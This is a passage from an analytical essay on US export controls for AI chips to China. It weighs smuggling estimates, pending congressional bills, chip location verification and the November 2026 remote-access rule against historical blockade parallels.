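FDD predicts nearly the opposite from the same facts. It argues that limited sales relieve the pressure on Chinese companies while they prepare to switch to domestic chips, so China gets computing power now and still ends its reliance on foreign chips later. Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, similarly objected that China might receive millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities".

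Beijing's behaviour is some evidence that the dependence is real, since Chinese officials would hardly turn away scarce chips if they saw no danger in them. It is also the best argument against relying on the strategy, because a seller cannot keep a buyer dependent if the buyer's government refuses the goods or admits only enough to cover what its own industry cannot make. Napoleon's grain sales had a similar flaw. They would have hurt Britain only if losing gold did more harm than getting bread did good, and British ministers were free to decide that the bread was worth buying.

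### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

Supporters of licensing also argue that lawful sales put smugglers out of business. The H20 ban, which lasted from April to July 2025, is a rough test of this argument. If it is right, smuggling should have risen during the ban and fallen afterwards.

Smuggling probably rose after the H20 ban. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the ban. Demand for smuggled chips then seemed to fall, but almost no lawful H20s arrived over the following months, so they cannot have replaced many smuggled chips. Buyers may have been waiting for H20s they expected to get soon. The ban may not have caused the earlier rise, since many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which had only recently become available in large numbers and would have attracted smugglers anyway.

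The quantities are more informative than the timing. Nvidia told investors that the ban had cost it about $2.5 billion in H20 sales by late April and would cost another $8 billion in the following quarter. The reported smuggling replaced about a tenth of those lost sales by value.

It replaced a larger share of the computing power, because a B200 does more work per dollar:

- At about $12,000 each, $10.5 billion would have bought 875,000 H20s. Each has around 15 percent of the processing power of an H100, so together they equal about 130,000 H100s.
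- At about $61,000 each, $1 billion would have bought some 16,400 smuggled B200s, equal to about 41,000 H100s.

On these rough figures, smugglers replaced no more than about 30 percent of the lost computing power, even if the ban caused all their sales. Licensing the H20 would then have added roughly three units of computing power for each one it took from smugglers. Actual smuggling would have to be more than three times the reported amount for lawful sales to reduce the total. The H20 also has unusually fast memory, which makes it better at running finished models than its processing power suggests. If anything, then, the calculation understates what lawful sales would have added.

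Lawful sales may well reduce smuggling, but the evidence from 2025 gives little reason to think they reduce the number of useful chips in China. The H200 licences of 2026 are no better a test, because Beijing let in so few of the chips.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is trying to stop the executive from reversing the controls again. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump had said he would allow H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to the oversight of arms sales. The draft required the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 went to an adversary. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition in the White House, according to Roll Call (2026).

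In July lawmakers moved to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the version he accepted, which would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence.

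The act was not yet law on 5 December, though McGuire expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year. Its passage is likely but not certain. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

The two main provisions would bind a president to very different degrees. While the ban lasted, no official could license a Blackwell chip for China, even if the president agreed to it at a summit. Officials could still approve H200 sales case by case, and the 30-day review may do little to stop them. If the review follows the procedure for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution to block a sale, and the president could veto it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way.

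## Traceability and value: how chips differ from bulk goods

AI chips are worth far more for their weight than most goods that smugglers carried in the age of sail, so they are easier to move. In principle they are also easier to trace, because only a few companies make them, each chip can be individually identified, and they need electricity, software and maintenance to run.

### Dollars per kilogram

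*Value density* is the price of a good per kilogram. The modern prices in the table are rough because they are adjusted for inflation by multiplying 1810 dollars by 25 and 1860 dollars by 40.

| Good | Price per kilogram at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Iron rails, United States, 1860 | $0.05 | About $2 |
| Raw cotton, United States, 1860 | $0.24 | About $10 |
| Raw sugar, France, 1810 | $1.10 | About $28 |
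| Coffee, France, 1810 | $1.50 | About $38 |
| Eight-chip AI server, 2026 | $2,700 to $3,500 | $2,700 to $3,500 |

The sugar and coffee prices are double the duties in Napoleon's Trianon tariff, because the tariff took around half the value of the goods. This gives about 6 francs a kilogram for sugar and about 8 for coffee. Both were much cheaper in London. The rail and cotton prices, about $48 a ton and 11 cents a pound, are from the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* (1975). The server figures are the declared values of $350,000 to $450,000 that SemiAnalysis found in Chinese trade data, divided by 130 kilograms, the weight Nvidia's manual lists for its eight-chip DGX H100.

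A server is worth around 80 times as much per kilogram as coffee was in Napoleon's France. Loose chips are worth even more per kilogram. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs little more than a kilogram and costs about $25,000.

Flying a server to another country at $10 a kilogram costs less than half a percent of its value, so smugglers can easily afford a detour through two extra airports. If all the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's central estimate had travelled as eight-chip H100 servers, the servers would have weighed about 11,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly 100,000 tonnes of cotton that blockade-runners carried out of the Confederacy. Hong Kong's airport alone handles nearly five million tonnes of cargo a year, so officers who opened boxes at random would almost never find a server.

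### Why blockades favoured silk over rails

A blockade-runner risked the same ship whatever was in the hold. The break-even condition for smuggling shows what this did to prices. If q is the probability of capture, F the price of the ship and C the cost of the cargo, the lowest markup that covers the risk is

markup = (1 + qF/C) / (1 − q)

The *Robert E. Lee*, a $155,000 ship, carried roughly 130 tons of cotton on each outward run. The same weight of rails would have cost about $6,300 at the 1860 price. With a one-in-five risk of capture, the rails would have had to sell for 7.4 times their cost to cover the risk to the ship and cargo. A $200,000 hold of silk, medicines and fine cloth would have had to sell for only 1.44 times its cost. Iron takes up less room than cotton, so the ship could perhaps have carried twice the weight, but the rails would still have had to sell for 4.3 times their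 cost. Including coal and wages widens the gap.

The economists Robert Ekelund and Mark Thornton call this the Rhett Butler effect, after the blockade-runner in *Gone with the Wind*. In *The Union Blockade and Demoralization of the South* (1992), they argue from Confederate prices that bulky necessities became more expensive relative to luxuries, so owners filled their ships with luxuries while the South ran short of ordinary goods. In February 1864 the Confederate Congress banned many luxury imports to save space for military supplies. Rifles also suited blockade-running because they were valuable for their weight. An Enfield cost around $15 to $20 and weighed just over four kilograms, which made it about 80 times as valuable per kilogram as a rail.

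The South badly needed rails. Robert Black writes in *The Railroads of the Confederacy* (1952) that Southern mills rolled no new rails during the war, and railway companies tore up minor lines to repair the important ones. A mile of track took nearly 90 tons of iron, so 130 tons would have replaced about a mile and a half.

Similar arithmetic applies to chip smugglers, although their fixed costs are mostly for paperwork. If a shell company, false documents and a middleman's silence cost $20,000 per server, that is a fifth of the price of an old server worth $100,000, but less than a twentieth of the price of a new one worth $450,000. Smugglers should therefore prefer the newest chips, and they seem to. The two large deals with published prices involved H100s, many of the chips that dealers sold in mid-2025 were B200s, and the Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 concerns B300s. Buyers want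 the newest chips anyway, so it is hard to say how much smugglers' costs contribute to this pattern. Either way, a count of smuggled chips will increasingly understate the computing power that gets through.

### Few makers, many resellers

In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue alone had about 800 sugar plantations, and a British officer who wanted to stop its sugar had to find it at sea. Almost every restricted AI chip is designed by Nvidia or AMD and made in a TSMC factory, so a government that can pressure those companies can affect the whole supply at once. In November 2026, for example, Nvidia's partners stopped filling orders for four Southeast Asian countries within days of the new rule.

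The trade spreads out again after that. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, some through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and some through a few large distributors. The distributors usually sell to resellers, and there are a great many resellers around the world. Following every chip through all of them would be impractical, so Avellar and Grunewald think checks on export papers should concentrate on what American companies and their foreign subsidiaries sell directly.

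Nvidia and the server makers are not legally responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. Foreign resellers are also liable, but prosecuting one often requires extradition.

Because there are only a few makers, a corrupt insider can also do more damage. If the charges in New York and Taiwan are true, people inside Supermicro and Nvidia used their companies' reputations to get large orders past the checks. The $2.5 billion at issue is far more than any single planter in Saint-Domingue could have diverted.

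### Serial numbers and stickers

Sacks of sugar look much alike, so a court that wanted to know where one came from had to rely on papers and witnesses. Each AI chip has a serial number, and recent models also have a unique secret cryptographic key.

The Royal Navy marked its stores with a broad arrow and laid a coloured thread into its rope. Under a law of 1698, anyone found with marked goods could be punished unless they could show how they came by them, but dockyard theft continued. A further act of 1800 punished people for defacing the marks, which suggests that thieves had been doing so. The marks also identified only the owner, so a magistrate could tell that a coil of rope belonged to the king but not which ship it was missing from.

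A serial number can identify a particular item if somebody keeps a list of where each one should be. In 2026 the US government has no such list for AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings record how many chips companies have shipped to a place over time, not how many are there now. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require foreign buyers to keep inventories, but a small group of data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep them and report twice a year.

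Stickers are also easy to move. In the Supermicro case, the alleged accomplices needed only dummy servers and relabelled boxes to satisfy people counting serial numbers. A check of the secret key is much harder to fool, because the chip itself has to be switched on and respond. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen a large stock quickly and then testing the keys of a sample. A dummy would fail that test at once. But chips still in their boxes have to be unpacked and installed before anyone can test them, and the Megaspeed dispute was largely about boxed chips.

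### Electricity and buildings

Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, as much as a small town uses, along with a substation and a large cooling plant. A cluster of this size is hard to run in secret, whereas a merchant could split up a shipload of coffee and sell it discreetly in many places.

This helps more in Malaysia than in China. An inspector near Johor who knows roughly how many chips a company has imported can check that number against its building's electricity supply. Avellar and Grunewald note that this works even without exact records, because a company that has bought far more chips than its data centre can hold should have to explain why. The reason may be innocent, as the company may still be waiting for its building.

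American officials can rarely visit sites in China, and they can't detect smuggled chips from the country's total electricity use. Running 660,000 H100s would take about 0.9 gigawatts. China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of over 1,100 gigawatts, so the smuggled chips would account for less than a thousandth of it. A large data centre isn't evidence of smuggling either, because it could be running lawfully bought or Chinese chips.

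Smaller buyers, such as a university or a weapons laboratory, can also house a few dozen servers in an ordinary commercial building with a decent power supply. Electricity is therefore a fairly good check on companies that train the largest models but a poor one on the military users American officials worry about most.

Newer equipment could make installation harder to hide. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. A dealer can't split it into small lots without losing the fast links that make it worth buying. But Nvidia and its partners also sell the same generation of chips in ordinary eight-chip servers, which smugglers can keep choosing.

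### Software and repair

In 1783 an English manufacturer smuggled spinning and carding machines to Philadelphia in pieces, packed as crockery. He died before he could set them up, and nobody else in the city managed to. According to Doron Ben-Atar's *Trade Secrets* (2004), the machines eventually went back to Britain. Parliament's ban on skilled workers emigrating made sense because a machine was of little use without someone who understood it.

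Chips depend on their maker in a similar way, but less than one might expect. They need Nvidia's software, but anyone can download it. They also need repairs, which Nvidia will not provide for smuggled chips, but in July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China had begun to specialise in repairing restricted Nvidia chips. One in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of a chip's original price.

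Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the low failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. An American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the 8,400 annual repairs that the two Shenzhen companies could handle would imply nearly 1.9 million chips in service, probably more than China had of these models. Either the companies reported figures from their busiest months or chips in China fail more often, perhaps because their owners use them more heavily or because they were damaged in transit.

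Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model (2024) suggests that heavy use affects how often chips fail. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, 220 faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training, a rate equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year. Many of those chips probably needed a restart rather than a repair. Even if 9 percent were lost for good each year, an owner with no access to repairs would still have more than 60 percent of the chips after five years. Refusing repairs makes smuggled chips somewhat less reliable and more expensive to run, but not useless.

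Buyers of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines depend heavily on the company. Each machine fills several cargo planes, the Dutch company makes only a few dozen a year, and its engineers install and maintain them. No public report through the end of 2025 described smugglers getting a complete one into China. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would make use of this dependence. According to Faisal, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Nvidia's chips are far smaller and more numerous, and they work without visits from an engineer.

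### Goods that last

People ate the sugar that reached Hamburg in 1810, so merchants had to smuggle more by the next year. A smuggled chip keeps working for years, but it falls behind newer chips. The B200 came out about two years after the H100, which was released in 2022, and is about two and a half times as powerful, an improvement of roughly 1.6 times a year.

In a simple model, smugglers bring in the same number of the newest chips every year, each year's chips are 1.6 times as powerful as the last, and every chip works for five years. If enforcement then stops all smuggling, about 94 percent of the smuggled computing power remains a year later, because only the oldest and weakest chips have worn out. Measured in the newest chips that an American company could buy by then, the smuggled computing power has fallen to 59 percent of what it was, and after another year to about a third.

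Stricter controls in 2027 would therefore have little immediate effect on how much Chinese companies can compute, and critics could easily mistake this for failure. The effect would appear over two or three years as American companies moved ahead. Napoleon's customs officers saw results sooner, because closing the coast emptied the shops within months.

Durable goods also leave evidence for longer. Investigators in 1809 could not examine coffee that had already been drunk, but a chip that went missing in 2025 may still be running in 2029 with the same key inside it.

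### How a chip can show where it is

*Location verification* is any technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Officials and researchers most often discuss a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known address, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the answer came from that chip, and records how long the round trip took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

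Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has at most t/2 milliseconds to reach the chip, so the distance d has an upper limit:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cables wind and network equipment adds delay. An inspector who distrusts the figure for fibre can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The limit is then 1,500 kilometres.

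This check is more useful in places farther from China. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore in less than 13 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip just across the strait in Johor should respond in a few milliseconds. Hanoi, however, is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to respond to a local landmark within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed, and ordinary network delays could make a chip that is in Hanoi fail the test.

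A fast answer shows that the key was within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. It doesn't show who was using the chip or what for, and the owner could ship it abroad the next day. A slow answer proves very little, since a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. A chip stolen on the way to the data centre gives no answer.

Much of the method's value comes from identifying chips that don't respond. A smuggler in Shenzhen can't be expected to report where his chips are, but if a company in Johor has registered 5,000 chips and only 2,000 respond, an inspector has a reason to visit. Similarly, under Jefferson's embargo, the captain of a coastal vessel had to bring back a certificate from the customs collector where the cargo landed, and a missing certificate suggested that the cargo had gone abroad. Captains who lacked certificates blamed storms. The owner of a chip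 that doesn't respond can say that it is broken, disconnected or still in its box, and this will often be true.

### Delay checks, audits and export papers

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check where chips are and think all six could be in use within about a year. BIS, the exporting company or an independent auditor could carry out most of them, although BIS has no system yet for accrediting auditors.

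| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main burden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export papers | Low | Collecting records from several companies | People forge papers |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Travel, staff and access to the site | The owner may stage the visit |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | Installing secure equipment | Video can be faked |
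| Directing a live video tour | Medium | Staff time at the site | Video can be faked, and the owner's staff hold the camera |
| Demanding that the owner send in particular chips at short notice | High | A register of chips and secure rooms at embassies | Does not work without a good register |
| Measuring signal delay | High | Software and a network of landmarks | Covers only chips that are installed and connected |

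The ratings are judgements made without testing the methods against anyone trying to cheat. "High" is supposed to mean that even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find a check difficult to evade. That seems generous for signal delay, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that owners can manipulate the timing and that a rival could compromise the landmarks. It also seems generous for site visits, given the Supermicro indictment. A dense network of landmarks and a register of where each chip belongs would make cheating harder, but neither exists yet.

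The delay check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald use an estimate that developing the software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 500 H100s. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. Visits cost far more per chip, which matters to an agency with 25 enforcement officials overseas. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use delay checks to flag suspicious cases, follow up by video, and visit only the most suspicious ones.

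Demanding chips back is the most unusual proposal. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A small sample is enough to catch large-scale diversion. If a fraction f of a company's chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them, the probability that it asks for at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

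If 40 percent of the chips are gone, a request for six picked at random has about a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. If 5 percent are gone, the same chance requires asking for about 60. If only one in a thousand is gone, a request for 60 will probably include no missing chips. The method would therefore work better on a company like Megaspeed than on a data centre where one technician sells a few spares. Removing a few chips for checking need not disrupt the owner much, because data centres already replace failed ones.

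These checks cover only declared chips. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that chip inspectors also need information from outside the sites they visit, such as trade records and company ownership.

### Nvidia's own tracking

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By December 2026 he was telling senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

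Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a free service that monitors the health of large groups of chips, checks them for tampering, and lets customers prove which chips they have and where. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang first faced Congress, Nvidia made it compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records are used in BIS's audits and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

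The tool covered just over 100,000 data centre chips at the time, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement should raise that number considerably, but it does not apply to a trading company that buys servers and rents nothing out, which is how prosecutors describe the buyer in the Supermicro case. Nvidia also decides how strictly to enforce its rule against its own customers, which is one reason members of Congress want a law.

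### The Chip Security Act

Eight U.S. House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would oblige the commerce secretary to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip.

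The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists as options inspections of data centres, statements from companies and signals that reveal a chip's location. A department that wanted to please the industry could comply by choosing company statements, which would add little protection beyond the papers that smugglers already forge.

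The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the texts and shows that the approved version had longer deadlines than the original.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
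| Companies must report tampering or a failed check | 180 days | One year |
| The Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| The department requires stronger mechanisms | "Shall" require suitable ones | "May" require them within two years of the assessment |

If the act became law in December 2026 on these terms, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be until December 2030. Smugglers would have a year's notice to move chips before the basic checks began. These are the latest dates allowed, so the department could act sooner.

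Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, raises a more serious objection to the bill's wording on inspections. The bill mentions "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced, and a company that knows the date can prepare. The criticism is fair, but the Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its own rules, and it would be odd if it did not after the Supermicro case. Rehman also notes that the bill allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without that record, most of the checks above would be much weaker.

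### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about it.

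Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and the company has since released a tool that performs some of the required functions. Calling the checks "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend for Nvidia's recent products, but calling them "untested" is fair, because nobody has run delay checks on hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries, some of them behind slow or unreliable connections. Testing at that scale requires deploying the checks, and a law that started with a few high-risk countries would be one way to find out how often chips that have not been smuggled fail them.

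Chinese officials fear that a chip that can report its location might contain other hidden controls. Vietnam Star, a news site, reports that they warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". In August 2025, Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had any backdoor (a hidden way in) or kill switch (a way to turn them off remotely). A chip needs neither to answer a landmark. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the bill did not require kill switches, and it prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

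The fear has some basis, since Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect and run. This would give the US government much of the power over a buyer's machines that Beijing worries about. It would also do more against smuggling than any location check, because a smuggled chip without a licence would be useless, whereas a chip that fails to answer a location check keeps computing. Lawful buyers in Malaysia or Germany might reasonably hesitate to build a business on chips that Washington could decline to license.

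In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act were about to join the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who gave the last approval, had not publicly signalled support before, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 percent.

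Even a well-enforced act would do little about the chips that smugglers have already delivered. It would apply to exports and transfers after its deadline, and the owner of an H100 in Shenzhen has no reason to install new software that reports the chip's location. Those chips will stay in use until they break or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

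## Using chips abroad instead of importing them

A company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia over a network without importing them. This is called *remote access*, and it has no close parallel in the age of sail, when a merchant who wanted to sell sugar in Hamburg in 1810 had to get the sugar there. Remote access was generally lawful until November 2026, so most of the Chinese companies that used it before then were not smuggling.

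### How rented computing works

A data centre operator in Johor, for example, installs servers and sells time on them, often on contracts of months or years. The customer's engineers log in from China, upload their data and programs, and start the job. If they are training a model, the chips process the data for weeks and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The engineers then download the weights. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card.

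The finished model can also stay in Johor. When a user in Shanghai types a question, the chips in Malaysia generate the answer, and only a little text crosses the border in each direction.

Training data can be much bulkier. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. But Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so companies have to do some of their training in China.

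### Neutral trading houses and neutral ports

The nearest parallel in trade is enemy investment in a neutral trading house. A Dutch or French investor could put money into a firm in Emden or Copenhagen, which traded in its own name and sent back the profits. Like a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, the investor benefited from property that stayed in a neutral country under someone else's name. The firm could send the profits as a bill of exchange, a written order to pay, which was as easy to carry past a blockade as any letter. But the investor received only money, and a share in a Danish firm could not relieve a gunpowder shortage in France unless a ship carried powder past the Royal Navy.

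Neutral ports are a slightly closer parallel, because a country at war could use them where they were. In April 1793 Edmond-Charles Genêt, the new French envoy to the United States, landed at Charleston and began fitting out privateers, privately owned warships, to attack British merchant ships. France gained the use of American docks and sailors without shipping anything home. President Washington's government ordered a stop to the practice within months, and Congress made it a crime in 1794. The host country could therefore withdraw the service, as a data centre operator can. The parallel is limited because a model trained in Johor can be used in Beijing the same day, while a privateer fitted out in Charleston could operate only at sea.

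Even a mill across the border would have been easier to police than a data centre, because a farmer who sent grain there needed flour back, and flour weighs nearly as much as the grain.

### Who rents, and how much

Chinese companies have rented chips in several countries. Besides Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, had sold the machines containing them to an Indonesian telecoms company for about $100 million. The next month, the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips run by Datasection, a Japanese company. Chip rental therefore extends well beyond the countries that BIS considers likely smuggling routes.

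BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced its November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Two outside estimates suggest about a million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese AI companies rent 24 percent of their computing power abroad, which would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if that share applies to the total projected for the end of 2026. ChinaTalk gives smuggled chips as a share of the total both with and without rented chips, and comparing the two shares implies that about a million H100-equivalents were rented at the end of 2025.

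On these estimates, Chinese companies get more computing power from renting than from smuggling. The Institute for Progress's figures are close (24 percent from renting and 22 percent from smuggling), but in ChinaTalk's, renting provides more than twice as much. The age-of-sail record suggests smuggling would provide more, because buyers then needed the goods at home, and this is the clearest case so far where a prediction from that record is wrong.

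### The law before November 2026

BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note by the law firm Wiley. Customers used the machines remotely but received no controlled goods or software.

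Whether a licence was needed therefore depended on who received the servers. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could rent time on a server that it would have needed a licence to buy. Some limits applied, such as a ban on knowingly helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

The new rule makes it slightly less clear whether earlier remote access was legal. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies this access. BIS may therefore try to treat some of those arrangements as violations.

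### The end-use control

The November 2026 rule is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on what someone will do with the chips. It does not declare computing itself to be an export. The table combines the rule's text, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, with Morrison Foerster's analysis.

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad, knowing that a data centre will use them to give a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is |
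| "Significant" volume | More than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several that operators have linked to work as one |
| Changes of use | A data centre that starts giving such customers this much computing after its chips arrive needs a licence too |
| Existing providers | They must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions" |
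| Exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use |
| Due diligence | Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership or control |

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would take about five months on 760 H100s. Training a leading model in 2026 takes far more chip time, so a company that stays under the threshold can run a finished model for many customers or train a modest one, but it can't train one that competes with the leading models.

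A company could also rent 700 H100s in each of five unrelated data centres. That would work well for answering users' questions, because the company can divide them among many sites. Training one large model across the sites would be slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and linking the sites closely enough to train well might make them count as one data centre. The rule therefore restricts training more than everyday use. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they do, they will want more chips in China, so the rule could increase demand for smuggled ones.

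The exemption for recommender systems covers a large business, since ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on them. But the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and an inspector would need to see the programs to know which they were doing.

The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. A Chinese company could thus need a licence for its supplier in Johor but not for one in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which Nanos and colleagues list among pending bills, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, which could close this gap.

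### Checking the customer after the chips arrive

Customs officers check a cargo when it crosses the border, but a limit on remote access depends on facts that can change at any time, including who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it uses. A customer that passes every check could have a hidden Chinese owner two months later. A Singaporean company could also rent 2,000 chips and let engineers in Shenzhen use half of them through its own staff's accounts. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator has to discover it first.

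Operators can see payments, network addresses and electricity use, but they often can't see what a customer's programs are doing. This is partly deliberate, because few companies would put their data where the operator could read it. A location check would not help either, because it would correctly show that the chips were in Johor.

BIS has too few officials overseas to do the checking itself, so much of it will fall to the companies that sell and run the servers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was already requiring its overseas cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business. After the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was for Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting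 to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

That condition is much stricter than the law, which allows rentals below the threshold. It is also easier to apply, because a seller who refuses all Chinese customers does not have to count chips or decide what a recommender system is. But it gives an operator who wants Chinese business a stronger reason to hide that business, and some companies lose lawful customers.

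### Cutting off access and seizing goods

Remote access can be revoked, which gives the enforcer an advantage that no admiral had. Once a cargo of gunpowder had reached the rebels in 1776, Britain could not get it back. An operator who discovers a forbidden customer can close the account in minutes, which frees the chips for someone else.

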